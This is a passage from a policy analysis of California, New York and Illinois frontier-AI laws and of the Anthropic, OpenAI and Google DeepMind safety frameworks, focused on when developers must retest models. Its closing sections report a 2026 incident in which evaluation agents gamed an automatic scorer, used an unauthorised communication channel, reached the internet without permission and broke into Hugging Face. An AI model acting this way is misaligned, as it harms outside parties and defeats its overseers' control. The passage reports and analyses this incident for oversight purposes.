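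The finding would not count as a critical safety incident either. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count only if it met one of these descriptions, whereas the EU Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach in itself.

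In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature wrote that incident reporting would help the government respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. But under the act's rules, a developer that discovers such a capability in a test, before anyone has used it, has no incident to report.

### Whether a developer must correct an outdated report

SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. If a finding disproves the safety conclusion in a published report, this ban might seem to require the developer to correct the report.

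That is difficult to argue from the wording, because the ban covers making a statement and exempts one that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The natural test is what the developer knew when it published. Where SB 53 does deal with later information, it makes the update optional. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may file an amended report".

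New York and Illinois require large developers to file a separate disclosure statement and renew it whenever its contents materially change. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer may have to update it after moving its headquarters. A developer does not have to tell the state when it learns that its model is much better at hacking than it had reported.

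An attorney general could argue that California courts must construe SB 53 liberally, and that a company is still making the statements in a report if it leaves the report on its website as the description of a model it sells. This is plausible but untested. A safer case would rest on something the developer said after the finding. If the developer repeated the old conclusion in a sales document or in the report on its next model, it could no longer claim that the statement was reasonable. So the ban limits what a developer may say once it knows of a finding, but probably doesn't require it to say anything.

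The ban also gives developers a reason to word their claims narrowly. If someone else later reaches 45%, that result could make "The model cannot carry out serious attacks" false, while "The model solved 20% of our hacking tasks with these tools" would still be true.

The state might learn of an ignored finding only from the company's staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, but the legislature removed protection for contractors before passing the bill. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

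### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. It has the same rule on new and substantially modified models, and the developer again decides which modifications are substantial.

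The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in the detail it requires and in how it supervises developers. A framework must describe the developer's approach "in detail", which might rule out the vaguest criteria. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. The internal-use summaries are due quarterly unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule. Each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

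The office can also make rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Without a new statute, it could probably use this power to make developers report important capability findings. A rule requiring them to retest a model would be harder to defend, because the power concerns information.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses much the same text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. Its incident deadlines and maximum penalties match New York's. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of each large developer, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

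Legislators in California and New York had also considered audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's law also included audits.

### What an Illinois auditor could check

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. It may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

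If a framework promises new tests whenever a credible outside result exceeds the developer's own by 20 points, the auditor could search internal messages and test logs for such results and check whether the tests followed. The auditor could also check whether the developer applied its definition of "substantially modified" consistently, and compare the company's public statements with its private results. That comparison makes the ban on misleading statements harder to evade than in California.

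Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate "as intended". For re-evaluation, the developer decides what is intended. If its framework commits it only to reassess "as appropriate", an auditor will struggle to show that the company broke that commitment. The auditor has to report whether the developer followed its own criteria, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those criteria were strict enough.

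The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the model, and "materials" most naturally means documents and records, so an auditor who suspected that better tools would reveal a dangerous ability could not insist on trying them. The auditor also cannot order the developer to re-evaluate the model. The audit report must explain material deviations and include any recommendations, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Because audits are annual, an auditor might not review a finding made just after one audit until nearly a year later.

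### California's new rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to have an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 explicitly imposes no such requirement, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It directs California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029, and auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This last rule could stop an organisation that ran a model's original safety tests from auditing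 them, though it may know their weaknesses best.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law doesn't limit how old the audit can be, so courts may have to decide how much weight to give an audit that predates a capability finding.

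SB 813 could affect re-evaluation more through its working groups, where engineers from competing companies and safety experts will help identify standards. The groups could agree on when a test result stops being valid, but the law does not assign them that task. Newsom followed the two laws with an executive order on 18 September that brought forward some of their deadlines by about a year. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. Auditors on site could see findings as they arose rather than reconstruct them a year later.

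### The argument over developer-defined triggers

One argument for letting developers write their own triggers is that the science changes quickly. A statute that fixed one of today's measures, such as training compute or METR's time horizon, would also fix that measure's weaknesses in law. Developers can revise a framework in weeks, and because frameworks are public, outsiders can compare them and press companies with weaker ones to improve.

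There was also a political reason to let developers define the triggers. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" by comparison, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reported that analysts thought Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because it favored disclosure over engineering mandates. A bill that set the triggers itself might not have become law.

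The objection to this approach is that it sets no common minimum standard. Two companies can have the same evidence about equally capable models, yet only the one with the stricter framework has to act. Because developers are penalized for breaking their own commitments, a precise trigger creates much more legal risk than a vague one. A developer can also loosen a trigger it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The lack of a common standard is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding in SB 53 that reporting should be "standardized, and objective".

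Flexibility is a good reason to keep specific scores and token counts out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to let a framework omit any mention of new knowledge. Lawmakers could require every framework to name the kinds of outside evidence that would lead to new tests, and let the developer choose the measures and numbers. Measure 7.6 of the EU Code already takes roughly this approach, with a general duty and a list of examples.

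### The hacking example under the three laws

The table applies the three laws to the running example, in which an outside team's tools raise a model's hacking score from 20% to 45%. It assumes that the model's maker is a large frontier developer and that all the duties have taken effect.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer retest after the outside result? | Only if its framework promises this | Only if its framework promises this | Only if its framework promises this |
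| Must it publish a new report if it adds the tools to its product? | Only if the model then counts as "substantially modified" | Same, but the framework must explain the criteria "in detail" | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries |
| How soon must it report a critical safety incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks its conduct? | Attorney general | Attorney general and a dedicated office | Attorney general, emergency management agency and yearly auditor |

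If the developer promised in its framework to retest after any gain of 20 points or more, the laws of all three states require it to do so after the 25-point jump. It only has to run the tests it promised, which might be just the hacking suite. People can keep using the model with the new tools in the meantime, because none of the three acts requires an interim measure or lets an official order one after a capability finding.

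## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

Because the state laws leave the triggers to developers, whether a developer must retest in the US depends largely on what it has promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy before any of those laws existed. Each policy sets capability thresholds and describes how the company tests for them. All three companies first scheduled tests based partly on training compute, then replaced that schedule with judgements about whether a model has become significantly more capable.

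### Why the first policies counted compute

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required them after every doubling of effective compute and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

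These multiples lead to different amounts of testing. If effective compute grows a hundredfold, a company that tests after every twofold rise completes six rounds, compared with three for every fourfold rise and two for every sixfold rise. In general, a company that tests after every k-fold rise completes ln G / ln k rounds, rounded down, when effective compute grows by a factor of G.

Compute was a sensible basis for a rule in 2023. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute the run will use, and can book testers and plan when to stop for them. Staff under pressure would also find a ratio hard to dispute. And capabilities had risen fairly smoothly with scale, so companies had some hope of predicting how much a model could improve between two rounds of tests.

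Anthropic wanted its tests to include a safety margin, so that a model that passed would stay below the capability threshold even with six times as much effective compute. The next tests were due after a fourfold increase, when effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the margin ran out.

That reasoning fails when the gains come from post-training or tools. Gains from new tools and fine-tuning can be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute. If that increase multiplies with the growth in effective compute since the last test, the buffer lasts only while the product is less than six. With no extra training, tools and fine-tuning worth a sixfold increase would use up the whole buffer, but the fourfold rule would not require a test because effective compute has not grown. A model with twice the effective compute and tools worth a factor of five has advanced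 tenfold, and the rule still does not require a test. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of these gains are rough, but they are large enough to make a sixfold buffer unreliable.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind addressed this gap by setting fixed intervals for repeating evaluations, since they had no good measure of how much post-training improvements add to a model's capabilities. With a fixed interval, an evaluation comes due even if nobody has noticed a change. But there may be several important changes in three months, or none.

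### Anthropic's lapses and the six-month interval

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after a year and found that it had broken its own rules in small ways. It describes four instances on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's best-known departure from its policy was finishing a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation, which made the results better. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with tasks it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

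The other two lapses matter more for anyone relying on the results. Some evaluations did not use basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had no techniques for confidently predicting a buffer, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

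Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That may be right for 2024 models, which were far weaker than today's. But without the buffer, nobody could show that a model that passed one round of evaluations would still be below the threshold at the next, even if the company met every deadline. This removed the justification for the fourfold interval.

Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but extended the calendar interval to six months' worth of post-training improvements. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the three-month interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. The three-day delay is a small example of this conflict, since testers had to choose between finishing on time and getting a more accurate result. An accurate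 result that arrives late is usually more useful than a punctual one that underestimates the model.

At the same time, Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and a rule on using 1% of compute for elicitation. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from real adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. The company also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

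Version 2 turned one capability threshold into a trigger for re-evaluation. Under the first version, a model that could replicate and adapt by itself would automatically have required stronger safeguards. Version 2 made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Compared with a threshold, a checkpoint gives a company less reason to explain away an ambiguous result, because the company would have to run more tests rather than hold back a product.

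By early 2026, the tests had become less decisive. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

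### From scheduled tests to Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, completely rewrote the previous version. It replaced scheduled tests of each model with a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all publicly released models and any internally used model that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must include test results and other evidence, describe the safeguards in place, assess the remaining risk, and explain why the company believes the benefits justify that risk.

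This approach has advantages over a compute rule. A Risk Report covers capabilities, safeguards and ways harm could happen, so a new finding can change its conclusion even if training compute has not grown. Each report also covers every public model, so Anthropic has to regularly revisit models it released long ago. But the policy no longer requires new tests when compute grows by a set multiple, and it does not require Anthropic to rerun old tests for each report.

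Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must sometimes publish an "off-cycle" update on a single model. Version 3.3 (May 2026) revised the rules for these updates, and the list of changes in version 3.4 (July 2026) does not mention them. Version 3.4 was still the policy in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written partly by a bot, examined its thresholds. Under section 3.1 of that version, there are two triggers:

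1. Anthropic releases a model to the public and determines that it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development (R&D).
2. Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated R&D that significantly exceed those of every model for which it has publicly analysed such risks.

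The update is due when Anthropic deploys the model publicly, or within 30 days of the determination if the model is internal. It must analyse the model's relevant risks, for example by explaining how the model's capabilities and propensities change earlier analyses. The policy doesn't specify any other contents or expressly require new tests, so Anthropic could meet the requirement by reasoning from results it already has.

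The earlier wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was broader. It compared a new model only with those in Risk Reports. The comparison now includes any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly, for instance in a system card (a document on a model's tests and risks that accompanies its release), so an earlier system card can raise the level that a new model must exceed. Version 3.1's trigger for internal models also covered every risk for which the policy had a threshold, while the current one omits chemical and biological weapons.

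Each change reduces the number of findings that require an update, though there is a reasonable case for both. If the company has already published a full analysis of an equally capable model, a second analysis may add little. An internal model is also less likely to help an outsider make a weapon, unless someone steals it or an employee misuses it.

The 30-day period begins when Anthropic makes a determination, but the policy sets no deadline for making it. If an internal test on 1 March suggested that a model could sabotage other systems without detection, and staff argued about the result until 1 May, the update would be due at the end of May, three months after the test. The EU Code's duty, by contrast, begins when there are reasonable grounds for doubt, even if the company hasn't made a determination.

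### Findings that do not trigger an update

Neither trigger clearly applies when someone discovers new abilities in a model that is already public. Anthropic isn't releasing anything at that point. Its staff probably use the public model too, so one could treat it as an internal model. But that trigger requires greater risks than those of the models the company has already analysed, and this model is one of them. One could answer that the new risk exceeds what the company analysed, which fits the purpose of the rule better but not its wording.

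The next Risk Report should include the discovery if it bears on one of the risks the policy covers, but the discovery could go without a public analysis for about seven months. Since July, each report has described Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If someone makes a discovery just after that date, Anthropic can publish the report a month later without it, then take another six months to publish the next one.

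Anthropic can choose to include information from after the coverage date. It introduced the date because it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, which is difficult if the facts change during the final weeks of drafting. The same conflict between speed and quality led it to abandon the three-month interval. A separate rule for urgent findings would resolve this conflict, and the off-cycle update could serve as that rule if discoveries about public models triggered it.

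In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions could be wrong if models have stronger covert abilities than it believes or if their capabilities change suddenly with scale. Its scaling policy does not require it to turn these limitations into triggers, whereas the EU Code does this with the conditions that a developer lists in its Model Report.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

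In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated R&D, but had not concluded that any particular model had crossed it. The case shows how hard it is to define a trigger for a capability that no single test can measure.

Either of two conditions meets the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the normal rate and that automation plausibly account for much of the increase.

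Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress at double the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year rather than an 18-fold one.

Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the threshold concerned the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it made the threshold harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, and continuing the trend must seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration. Previously, it was enough that the trend "could" do so. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, and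 that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

According to Zinner, Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, which is 0.03 below the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimates are too uncertain for such a small gap to determine whether a duty applies.

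On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the company's pace rather than a single model.

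The policy usefully allows a decision based on a forecast. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waits for proof will respond late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they see the data behind it, and Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions covered forecasts for future models.

The policy also leaves unclear whether a company-wide determination can trigger an external review. Anthropic must obtain one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers "highly capable" models, which include any model that the company concludes crosses the R&D threshold. A company-wide determination doesn't identify such a model. It is also unclear whether the determination requires an off-cycle update, since both triggers for those updates concern individual models. In its filing, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.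 Co-founder Sam McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stands in relation to the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### OpenAI: from compute to deployment

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. It gave a twofold increase in compute as one example of when this would apply. In April 2025, it replaced the framework with a version that has no compute multiple.

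The 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the resulting risks in an earlier safeguards report. Two of its four examples are new systems: every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees use it. The other two concern systems OpenAI has already evaluated in some form. One is a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The other is a minor update to a model, or a smaller copy of one, that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable.

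This rule is better than the twofold multiple in one respect, because it also covers changes that leave training compute the same. If OpenAI gives a model internet access and a better memory, the company has to ask whether its earlier report still describes the product. Like the EU Code's main rule, this one depends on whether the old evidence is still valid.

OpenAI can't know that a minor update is unexpectedly capable until it tests the update, so the rule in the example about unexpected gains works only if the company runs at least light tests on every update. The framework's automated evaluations can serve as these tests, with more expensive expert studies where necessary. Like the EU Code's light tests, though, the automated evaluations may miss abilities that need strong elicitation.

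All four examples depend on something that OpenAI deploys or changes. None covers new knowledge about an unchanged model, such as an outside team doubling the model's hacking score with its own tools. They are only examples, so OpenAI could still decide to re-evaluate in such a case, but if it didn't, it would be much harder to show that it had broken a promise.

In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was again revising its framework, after GPT-6 Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company still used the existing thresholds on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described how the company collected more evidence and ran additional evaluations after an initial warning, then concluded that the model was Critical. A Critical model with the right tools and access can find unknown security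 flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because the definition includes tools, better tools should be relevant evidence even if the model is unchanged.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety reviews at fixed points in a model's development. A model begins in sealed research environments, then goes to employees for practical work, and then to the public. It needs a review before each move, and OpenAI assesses whether its protections suit both the model's capabilities and its access. Each move is a clear trigger, because the model cannot reach more people until the review is done. But public release is the last stage, so OpenAI would need a different trigger for findings made after it.

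### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

A developer can also avoid a duty by classifying a model as one the duty does not cover. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card.

Critics objected that GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4o, its predecessor, in some respects. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. The dispute was about OpenAI not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, and the missing card does not show that OpenAI failed to test the model.

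When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3, the company's strongest reasoning model. If a developer has carefully tested a stronger model, a weaker one probably adds little risk. Under the EU Code, a company can use much the same reasoning for "similarly safe or safer" models, but only after comparing the two models, whereas it can call a model "not frontier" without any comparison.

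The comparison was harder to check because OpenAI released o3 and its system card on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. For those two days, outsiders could not read the safety results for o3, the model that supposedly made a separate system card for GPT-4.1 unnecessary.

"Frontier" can mean the most capable model in the world, the most capable from one company, or any model that clearly improves on the one it replaces. GPT-4.1 qualified only under the last meaning, which is the most relevant to customers who switch from the old model. Anthropic's current trigger for public releases has a similar weakness. It requires an off-cycle update only when a new model is significantly more capable than every model the company has analysed, so a model that greatly improves on a cheap product but remains below the flagship doesn't need one.

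SB 53 has since made the label less important in California, where a new model that exceeds the compute limit needs a transparency report whatever the company calls it. The label still affects duties that exist only in a company's own policy.

### Google DeepMind: from sixfold rises to material changes

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Its 2024 framework paired the sixfold and three-month intervals with "early warning" tests, which were meant to flag a model early enough that it would not reach one of these levels before the next round of tests. Like Anthropic's buffer, this depended on predicting how much the model could improve between rounds.

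In February 2025 the company replaced the two intervals with a promise to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It also set "alert thresholds", scores that would warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. If progress became too fast for the safety buffer to seem adequate, the company could test more often or lower the threshold. A company that tracks progress carefully could respond faster under this rule than under a three-month one, but outsiders can't tell from the word "regularly" whether a test is overdue.

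The third version, from September 2025, is more specific. Google DeepMind assesses the risks of a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. The explanation, which closely follows the EU Code, is that a material change may have undermined the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

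This rule would cover an update that greatly improves a model's hacking ability, even if the update used little compute. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a new harness, which a company may regard as part of a product rather than a new version of the model. The rule also stops applying to a model once the company has released a more capable one, although customers may still use the old model. If an outsider then finds a dangerous ability in the old model, the rule would not require the company to assess it again.

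When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. The company can revise the case if monitoring after release shows that it needs to. Of the provisions in the three policies, this comes closest to a trigger based on new findings about an unchanged model. But it helps least when a model has no safety case because early tests underestimated it, which is when a later finding would be most important.

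### The argument over version 3

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's rewritten policy concerns what happens after a bad evaluation result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations.

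Later in 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included this change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" if the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made, including supporting SB 53, aggressively filtering biological content and delaying Claude Mythos.

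Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. In the policy's introduction, it argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause.

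Amodei has since gone somewhat further in public, writing in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company also paused some work in 2026 and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. These decisions are evidence that a flexible policy can coexist with caution, but the company made them voluntarily and could reverse them.

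GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, took a middle position on the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

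GovAI is right that an unkept promise has little value. The argument about competition is serious when a pause could last for months, but it is a much weaker reason for loose triggers. Anthropic would lose little ground to a rival by promising to rerun a relevant set of tests when a credible outsider reports a large jump in capability, and it could still decide how to respond to the result. The lapses under version 1 show that a rigid timetable can harm the quality of tests, but a trigger based on evidence would not force the company to test when nothing had happened.

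The promises may also be harder to enforce under state law than they appear. California can penalise a developer for breaking the framework that SB 53 requires, but Anthropic's SB 53 framework is separate from its scaling policy. Calvin wrote that this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, California could not penalise Anthropic under that rule for missing the 30-day deadline for an internal model. Anthropic has promised that a third party will review its compliance with the scaling policy's main procedures about once a year, but the reviewer cannot impose a fine.

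### The hacking example under the three policies

In the running example, an outside team's tools raise a public model's hacking score from 20% to 45%. The developer would have the most freedom under Anthropic's policy, which has no threshold for hacking and would require it to consider the result only as evidence about other risks, such as whether the model could sabotage the systems it works on. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for hacking, so the higher score would directly affect their conclusions, but neither has clearly promised to act on someone else's discovery about an unchanged model.

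If the developer then adds the tools to its own product, it is more likely to have to re-evaluate. The table uses Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's version of September 2025. None of these automatically triggers interim measures while the developer considers a result from outside the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
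| Must the developer retest after the outside result? | No, though its next Risk Report must cover the model | Not clearly, because its deployment has not changed | Not clearly, unless it has a safety case that the result undermines |
| Must it reassess if it adds the tools to its product? | Only if it treats this as releasing a "significantly more capable" model | Yes, if its old reports no longer reasonably apply | Yes, if this counts as a new version with meaningful new capabilities |
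| What must it produce? | A published analysis of the model's relevant risks | A new report on capabilities for its internal Safety Advisory Group | A further risk assessment |
| When is this due? | On release, or within 30 days of a determination about an internal model | Before the changed deployment | No fixed number of days |

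## What developers reassessed after the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each learned that its own models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cyber evaluations. The companies had designed these evaluations to measure hacking skill, not to test whether a model would attack outsiders. Neither company's policy had a clear rule for such a finding. Both companies stopped some work, ran new tests and restarted in stages, improvising most of these steps.

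### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI ran the exercises in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to show what the models could do. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model trained to persist and to work in groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

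METR sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices, one of them from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received exercises with no solution and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass anyway.

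Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents communicating in this way and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

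OpenAI handled these capability findings as security faults. The repairs it lists for 5 and 6 July all concern access to the service, not the models that had broken into it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was. If OpenAI had had a rule to stop any run that gained unauthorised internet access and report it to senior safety staff, that rule would have applied more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them more bluntly, as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

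### What OpenAI stopped in July

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Three days later, an alert about OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation. By 20 July, the two companies had matching evidence that pointed to OpenAI's agents.

That day OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, blocked the evaluation entirely and cut research workloads off from outside networks. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It then found one more saved version and shut that down on 29 July. The full shutdown took nine days, even though OpenAI controlled the systems the models ran on.

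The restrictions also covered models that were not involved. OpenAI paused research use of its frontier models in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared workloads one at a time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models intended for release. RL is a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI used the pause to harden its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring, but it did not give the start or end date.

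Clearing workloads individually is a proportionate way to restart, because low-risk research can resume before hacking exercises do. But OpenAI made each decision itself and did not publish a list of the workloads it had cleared.

OpenAI also adopted a rule that would have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff let a run continue without understanding what it meant. Staff should now pause an activity when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

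OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. It tested whether the protections around its commercial models would have prevented the incident and concluded that they would. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and instructions cut the rate at which a model attacked out-of-scope systems to less than 1% relative to the baseline. It was sensible to check this first, because customers use the model with those protections on, but the test did not establish whether Sol was better at hacking than its last evaluation had shown. On 7 August, OpenAI repeated Sol's existing "High" rating for hacking without describing a new assessment.

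### The Astra designation

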